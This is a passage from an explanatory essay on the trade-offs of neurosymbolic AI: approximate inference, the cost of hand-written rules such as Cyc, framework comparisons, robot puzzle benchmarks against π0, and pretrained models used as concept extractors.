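But the example avoids the calculation that makes systems like DeepProbLog computationally demanding. EffieDes never computes a total over all sequences, in training or in use. It also learns from proteins whose amino acids are all known, so it doesn't have to infer what its symbols mean from output labels alone. The reply therefore refutes the claim that neurosymbolic AI as a whole cannot scale, but not the narrower claim that exact probabilistic reasoning scales badly on many problems.

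### Which shortcuts weaken the guarantees

Marra and colleagues point out that training can often use approximate signals that take little computation, while certifying a system's outputs may require much more. An approximation in training can leave a system with worse concepts, but the finished system can still apply its rules exactly. A-NeSI, for example, adds the most probable digits by the ordinary rule. As with Logic Tensor Networks, the resulting trace is a real derivation but leaves out the less probable readings.

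Approximations in the finished system matter more:

| Method | What a user still knows about the probability |
|---|---|
| Exact circuit, with or without KLay | Its exact value |
| DPNL, run to the end | Its exact value |
| DPNL, stopped early | A range that is certain to contain it |
| Random sampling | An estimate that is probably close, given enough draws |
| Most probable readings only | A value that it cannot be below |
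| Learned approximation | An estimate with no known limit on its error |

If A-NeSI's second network produces the output, the user also loses the derivation, because another unreadable network sits between the concepts and the answer. Van Krieken and colleagues describe an optional symbolic filter that restores hard constraints by removing impossible choices at each step. For the sum of two digits, it prevents the network from answering 19.

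The direction of an error matters too. Suppose a car may go only if the probability of a collision is below 0.05, and the true probability is 0.06. A search that stops early might report a range of 0.03 to 0.07, and a car that acts on the upper limit would stop. A system that keeps only the most probable readings might find collisions with a total probability of 0.03 and let the car go. If the same system added up the most probable ways of crossing safely, it would underestimate the probability of a safe crossing, and the car would stop.

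## The cost of fixing concepts and rules in advance

An end-to-end network needs only labelled images, but before the driving system can learn anything, people have to choose its concepts, agree on what each one covers (such as whether a cyclist pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian) and write the rules that link the concepts to decisions. Someone then has to keep the concepts, definitions and rules up to date.

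### An obstacle, an exception and a new law

Suppose a fallen tree blocks the road, with no traffic light or pedestrian in sight. The network correctly assigns a probability of 0.02 to a red light and 0.01 to a pedestrian. The probability of "stop" is then 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.03, and the car drives into the tree. An engineer who reads the trace will find no mistake, because the probability of every listed concept is right.

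Adding training images of fallen trees labelled "stop" would make things worse. Under the rule, only a red light or a pedestrian can lead to "stop", so training would push the network to report one that isn't there. An end-to-end network could learn to stop for trees from the same images. The car instead needs a new concept, "obstacle", which somebody has to define, including whether it covers a plastic bag. It also needs training images for that concept and a new rule, (pedestrian ∨ red ∨ obstacle) ⇔ stop.

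In *Robots that Learn to Solve Symbolic Novelties with Self-Generated RL Simulations*, Thierauf and Scheutz write that symbolic systems are well known to need a predetermined set of facts and to struggle with anything new. They propose that the robot build its own simulation and explore in it to extend its symbols.

Exceptions add up in a similar way. A police officer may wave cars through a red light, which changes the rule to (pedestrian ∨ (red ∧ ¬waved through)) ⇔ stop. But the officer may be waving at another lane, or the light may be broken. Most exceptions need a new concept as well as a longer rule, and eight more yes-or-no concepts would increase the car's possible combinations from 8 to 2,048.

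Explicit rules make it easy to adapt to a change in the law, as long as the change involves only things the system can already detect. If cars may now pass red lights at night when nobody is crossing, a developer can take the time from a clock and write (pedestrian ∨ (red ∧ ¬night)) ⇔ stop. The system then applies the new law from the next image on. An end-to-end network would need new examples, and training on its old night-time images would reinforce the old law. If the new law instead requires cars to stop at amber, the rule is just as short, but the system has no concept for amber, so the developer faces the same work as with the tree.

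### Forty years of writing rules by hand

The most ambitious attempt to write everyday knowledge down in advance is Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984. It includes facts too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that an apple falls if you let go of it and that an apple is not bigger than a person (*An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, MIT Technology Review, 2016).

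*CYC*, Lenat's own account of the project, reports that by the mid-1990s, 100 person-years of work had produced about a million handwritten statements about roughly 100,000 concepts. Liu's 2025 obituary for the project, *Cyc*, puts the total after 40 years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is only about $7 per rule, so the project was expensive because everyday knowledge seems to need so many rules. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever achieved general intelligence, and partly blames the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp, which makes the project hard to judge from outside.

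In 2002, Cycorp and two other teams began encoding 70 pages of chemistry so that their systems could answer questions from an American exam for advanced high-school students. Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo* reports that the systems did about as well as people and that the encoding cost $10,000 per page. At that rate, encoding a 700-page textbook would cost $7 million.

The people who wrote the logic also knew too little chemistry to organize it well, according to Xconomy's *Vulcan’s “Digital Aristotle” Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions*. The project's manager told Xconomy in 2008 that the cost had fallen to $100 per page. If that is right, hand-built knowledge can be affordable within one school subject, which, unlike Cyc, already has a syllabus that fixes what to include.

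### What today's tools ask of their users

Neurosymbolic tools use far fewer rules than Cyc, but somebody still has to write them. Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, programmed four small tasks in three general-purpose tools and compared the work involved:

- DeepProbLog needs rules in its own logic language. Users also have to write the code that turns raw data into logical queries, and can't train on two queries at once.
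- Scallop uses rules in the style of Datalog, a database language, inside an ordinary Python program. Users have to know Datalog and, in some tasks, connect the networks' outputs to the final rule by hand.
- DomiKnowS works entirely in Python and represents concepts as a graph. It can use separate labels for every concept, but users have to write out all the possible queries in advance.

The number of queries can grow quickly. In one task, the system had to judge combined statements about two lists of numbers. Each list could have either of two properties, and the lists could be related in either of two ways, so the DeepProbLog version needed 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 separate queries, while the Scallop version needed only one general rule.

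The tools also differed in speed. These are training times in milliseconds per example:

| Task | DeepProbLog | Scallop | DomiKnowS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two handwritten digits | 5.8 | 6.5 | 37.7 |
| Learn who works where from combined statements | 20.7 | 1.5 | 14.9 |
| Judge two lists of numbers | 5.5 | 0.9 | 77.5 |
| Decide whether an image shows a red shape above a blue circle | 755.1 | 13.2 | 81.0 |

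Scallop was fastest on three of the four tasks, as Sinha and colleagues expected from its efficient design. A fourth tool, LEFT, took only 6.2 milliseconds on the image question, but it can handle only questions about images. The comparison covers time and memory but not accuracy, so it can't show whether the extra work a tool requires leads to better answers.

Sinha and colleagues complain that most tools discourage developers by leaving them the tedious job of connecting data, networks and rules. They hope that language models will write more of the rules. Such help would have made Cyc much cheaper to build, but people would still have to check the rules.

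### Sutton's argument and the reply

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that building in human knowledge is usually a mistake in the long run. In his examples from the history of the field, which include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers put what they know about a problem into a program, and this helps at first. As computing gets cheaper, general methods that can use more of it overtake the hand-built program, which has become too complicated to benefit from the extra computing.

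He recommends two general methods, learning and search. His argument therefore counts against Cyc, but much less against solvers and proof checkers, which contain very little subject knowledge and also benefit from more computing. AlphaProof fits his advice well because it combines a trained network with a large search.

Belle and Marcus argue that scale is not enough, because many applications will never have huge datasets and experts often know things that the available data do not reflect. They add that the lack of guarantees matters most where errors are dangerous. One of their examples of useful built-in knowledge is the geometric constraints in the design of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

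Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which the vast majority of members doubted that neural networks alone would reach human-level intelligence. Their views may have changed since the AI results of 2026, and a survey of opinion can't settle the question.

Experiments give each side some support. The digit-addition tests fit Belle and Marcus's view, since the built-in rule helped most when there were the fewest training examples, but that rule was already known. Controlling robots and answering questions about images are harder tests.

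### Robots that solve puzzles

A vision-language-action model is an end-to-end network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compares one such model, π0, with a neurosymbolic controller on a simulated version of the Towers of Hanoi. The robot has to move a tower of blocks from one platform to another, one block at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one.

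The neurosymbolic controller works in four steps:

1. A planner works out the sequence of moves from symbolic rules about which moves are possible.
2. An object detector locates the blocks in the camera images.
3. A small neural network, trained for that type of move, carries out the next move in the plan.
4. When the move is finished, the controller goes on to the next.

It learned from 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves and never saw anyone solve the puzzle. π0 was already trained on other robot data and received 300 further demonstrations, half of them complete solutions with three blocks. Duggan and colleagues also tested a version of π0 that received a correct plan, one instruction at a time:

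| | π0 | π0 with a correct plan | Neurosymbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move, success | 87% | 60% | 99% |
| Three blocks, success | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four blocks, success | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy for training (megajoules) | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.85 |
| Energy per three-block attempt (kilojoules) | 7.96 | 6.94 | 0.83 |

The neurosymbolic controller's advantage on the three-block puzzle may come mostly from handling single blocks more reliably, rather than from planning. The puzzle takes seven moves. If each move succeeds 87% of the time, independently of the others, all seven succeed 0.87⁷ ≈ 38% of the time, close to π0's 34%. At 99% per move, the figure is 93%, close to the neurosymbolic controller's 95%. Duggan and colleagues attribute most of π0's failures to imprecise movements. The neurosymbolic controller had a separate detector that located the blocks, which probably made its movements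 more precise.

The four-block puzzle is a better test of planning because neither system had trained on it. π0 began to carry out the three-block solution, while the planner worked out a new one. But π0 also failed when it received the right instructions, so a correct plan doesn't help much if the network can't follow it.

How much people had to specify in advance is also disputed. In *Beware of headlines touting impossible AI benefits, analysts warn*, a Computerworld article from March 2026, an analyst objected that someone still has to write all the rules. Matthias Scheutz, one of the study's authors, replied that the system learns the rules along with the movements. The system did learn the rules, but from demonstrations in which people had labelled the steps from one state to the next.

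The neurosymbolic controller used about 80 times less energy than π0 in training and 10 times less per three-block attempt. It used about 27 times less per solved puzzle, because π0 failed two out of three attempts. Some headlines turned this into a claim that AI could run on 100 times less power. Scheutz agreed that they were misleading, because the study was "targeting a special case".

*SkipVLA* (Agrawal, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches, and its savings may be more typical. A conventional motion planner moves the arm through empty space, and a vision-language-action model takes over to grasp or place an object. Tasks took as little as 40% of the usual time, and computing energy fell by as much as 52%, with the same success rate. The hybrid still uses the large network for the parts that are hard to describe in advance, so it saves less energy but can handle more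 kinds of task.

### Where end-to-end models stand now

Other studies from 2026 also found that symbolic structure helps. *NS-VLA* (2026) turns each instruction into a list of simple steps and tracks which step the robot has reached. On a real robot arm, it succeeded in 60 of 100 trials, while another vision-language-action model succeeded in 40 of 100.

In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters recognized objects in two simulated households, and a symbolic search chose the actions. This agent completed 94.5% of its tasks in one household and 90.3% in the other. When a model with 27 billion parameters chose the actions itself, it completed 62.5% and 26.9%. However, the search had an explicit description of which actions were possible and what they would do, while the larger model had to infer this as it went along.

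End-to-end models have meanwhile become much better at long tasks, which critics often cite as their weakness. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise one model's success on the long tasks in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for robot arms, from 17.3% to 97.6%. The model's average across all four groups of LIBERO tasks rose to 99.0%. On six tasks from another benchmark, the same method raised success from 31.9% to 90.0%.

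So end-to-end models no longer generally fail at long robot tasks. Puzzles with strict rules may still be harder for them, but π0 dates from 2024 and its results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The stronger argument for the neurosymbolic controller is now that it needed little data and energy. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, language models now also score far higher than readable programs found by search, but they cost much more per puzzle.

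### Replacing the concept extractor with a pretrained model

*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) suggests a compromise between built-in knowledge and scale. Developers would keep the symbolic program but prompt a large pretrained model for the concepts instead of training a concept extractor for each task. For the car, a developer could ask the model whether anything is blocking the road and pass the answer to the rule.

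They tested this on five tasks, including CLEVR, a collection of questions about computer-generated images of simple objects. A typical question asks what material a green cylinder is made of, and identifies it by comparing its size with another object's. The table shows how far the best system with a trained extractor was ahead of the best one with a prompted model, in percentage points:

| Task | Lead of the trained extractor |
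|---|---|
| Add five handwritten digits | +11 |
| Work out handwritten formulas | +25 |
| Identify plants from their leaves | +31 |
| Answer CLEVR questions | −15 |
| Find family relationships in a text | −39 |

The prompted models generally improved with size, which supports Sutton's view of perception. The trained extractors' lead also came partly from correct answers based on wrong concepts. On the leaf task, Stein and colleagues looked at images that only the trained system had classified correctly. Human judges found that it had identified the leaf's features correctly in just 16% of them. In the rest, it had named the right plant from the wrong features, much as the car might stop for a tree because it had reported a pedestrian. Slight noise in the images also reduced the trained extractors' accuracy more, by 21 percentage points in one test, compared with 6 for the prompted model.

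Stein and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash end to end, having it reason in words and answer the questions itself. On both CLEVR and the family relationships, the model did better when it only extracted the concepts and a program worked out the answer. The advantage of using the program grew as the family questions required more steps. This supports Belle and Marcus on reasoning, but newer models are far more capable than Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the gap may have narrowed or closed.

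A prompted extractor restores much of the flexibility lost by fixing concepts in advance. Developers can add "obstacle" or "amber light" by editing the prompt, without labels or retraining. They also no longer use the rule to train the network, so the rule can't push it into a reasoning shortcut. On rsbench's driving task, a network built on the pretrained model CLIP performed best when the rules changed.

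The drawback is that the concept extractor becomes even harder to understand. Stein and colleagues describe large pretrained models as black boxes. Such models can have billions of parameters, and the makers of commercial ones rarely let users examine them. If a provider updates its model, what the car classifies as an obstacle could suddenly change even though the car's rule stays the same. As with label-free concept bottleneck models, the developer also has to trust that the model applies each concept name as intended.

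Large models may also be too slow or expensive for a device such as a car. Stein and colleagues accept that small, specialized models will still be useful there, and suggest deriving them from large ones. They consider choosing the concepts and program the main remaining problem. In 2025, they found that models that wrote their own programs could do worse on CLEVR questions than models that answered directly. Code-writing models have since solved most of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so this problem is probably shrinking quickly.

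### Use outside research

There is little measured evidence from companies or public bodies that use neurosymbolic systems. WIRED's *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) reported that Goldman Sachs had used Cyc to monitor its computer systems and that the Cleveland Clinic had tried it in medical research. A leaked document suggested that the US National Security Agency had used it to look for terrorist threats. These reports show that large organizations were interested in Cyc, but not that it worked better or more cheaply than other software. Lenat told WIRED that Cyc was ready for the real world, but he was also its vendor.

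The best measured results in real software are probably Claude's security proofs for open-source libraries. That project avoided most of the costs of fixing concepts and rules in advance, because programmers had long agreed on what counts as a memory error and the specifications came from existing tests.
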